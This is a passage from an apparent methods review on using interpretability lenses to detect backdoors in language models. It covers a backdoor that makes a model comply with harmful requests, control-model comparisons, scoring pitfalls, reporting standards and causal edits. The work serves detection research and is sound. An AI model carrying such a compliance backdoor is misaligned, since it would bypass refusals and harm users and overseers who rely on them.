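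A word at the top of a list also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one version of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, words about refusing ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The lens had detected that fine-tuning changed something about refusals in both models.

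The scoring also matters here. Up to fifteen words about refusing counted as hits, and the method produces sixteen lists for each of 24 layers. If all 384 lists ordered the 72,558 eligible words at random, the best rank of any of fifteen targets would still be about 13 on average. A good rank in a single layer is therefore much weaker evidence than a good combined rank. The target words also came from comparing the backdoored model's answers with the control's, which a real auditor, who doesn't know the trigger, couldn't do.

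### What a paper should report

Other researchers can check a reading only if they can reproduce it and know what would count against it. A paper should give at least the following details.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Lens | type, fitted matrices or code, and the model it was fitted on |
| Layers | source and target layers, and whether the hidden state is the one entering or leaving a layer |
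| Normalization | which steps were applied, and any learned constant |
| Corpus | source, language, number and length of texts, and any positions left out |
| Positions | where the lens was applied, and whether this was decided before seeing the results |
| Scoring | word list, thresholds, and how many combinations were tried |
| Causal test | what was changed, where and by how much, and what happened under control edits |

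Some of these details seem minor but can reverse a result. The directions that Petrowitsch and colleagues decode have no natural sign, so a direction and its opposite describe the same change in the weights, and they decode both. Someone who decoded only one could find the words that the backdoor makes less likely and miss the ones it promotes. They also give enough detail for others to rebuild their Jacobian lens, which they fitted on 300 passages of Wikipedia text, leaving out the first 16 positions of each and always using the original model's unembedding.

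A few quick checks can catch errors before anyone interprets the readings. Kapl and colleagues, for example, confirmed that reading at full depth reproduces the model's own answers. Running a second lens on the same hidden states shows whether a conclusion depends on the first. For detection, a paper should also report how well the prompt or the output alone does, since the lens is worth using only if it adds something to them.

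The causal test has to match the claim. Steering a model from Devanagari to Latin script shows that researchers can control the script, but to show that the model first spells a word in Latin letters, they need to change one of those letters and predict the new output. They should record that prediction before making the edit, and the paper should report it along with the strength of the edit and the result of an equally strong edit toward an unrelated word. If the edit fails, copying the whole hidden state from another prompt, as Zahedi and colleagues did, can show whether the lens vector missed something that the model uses.
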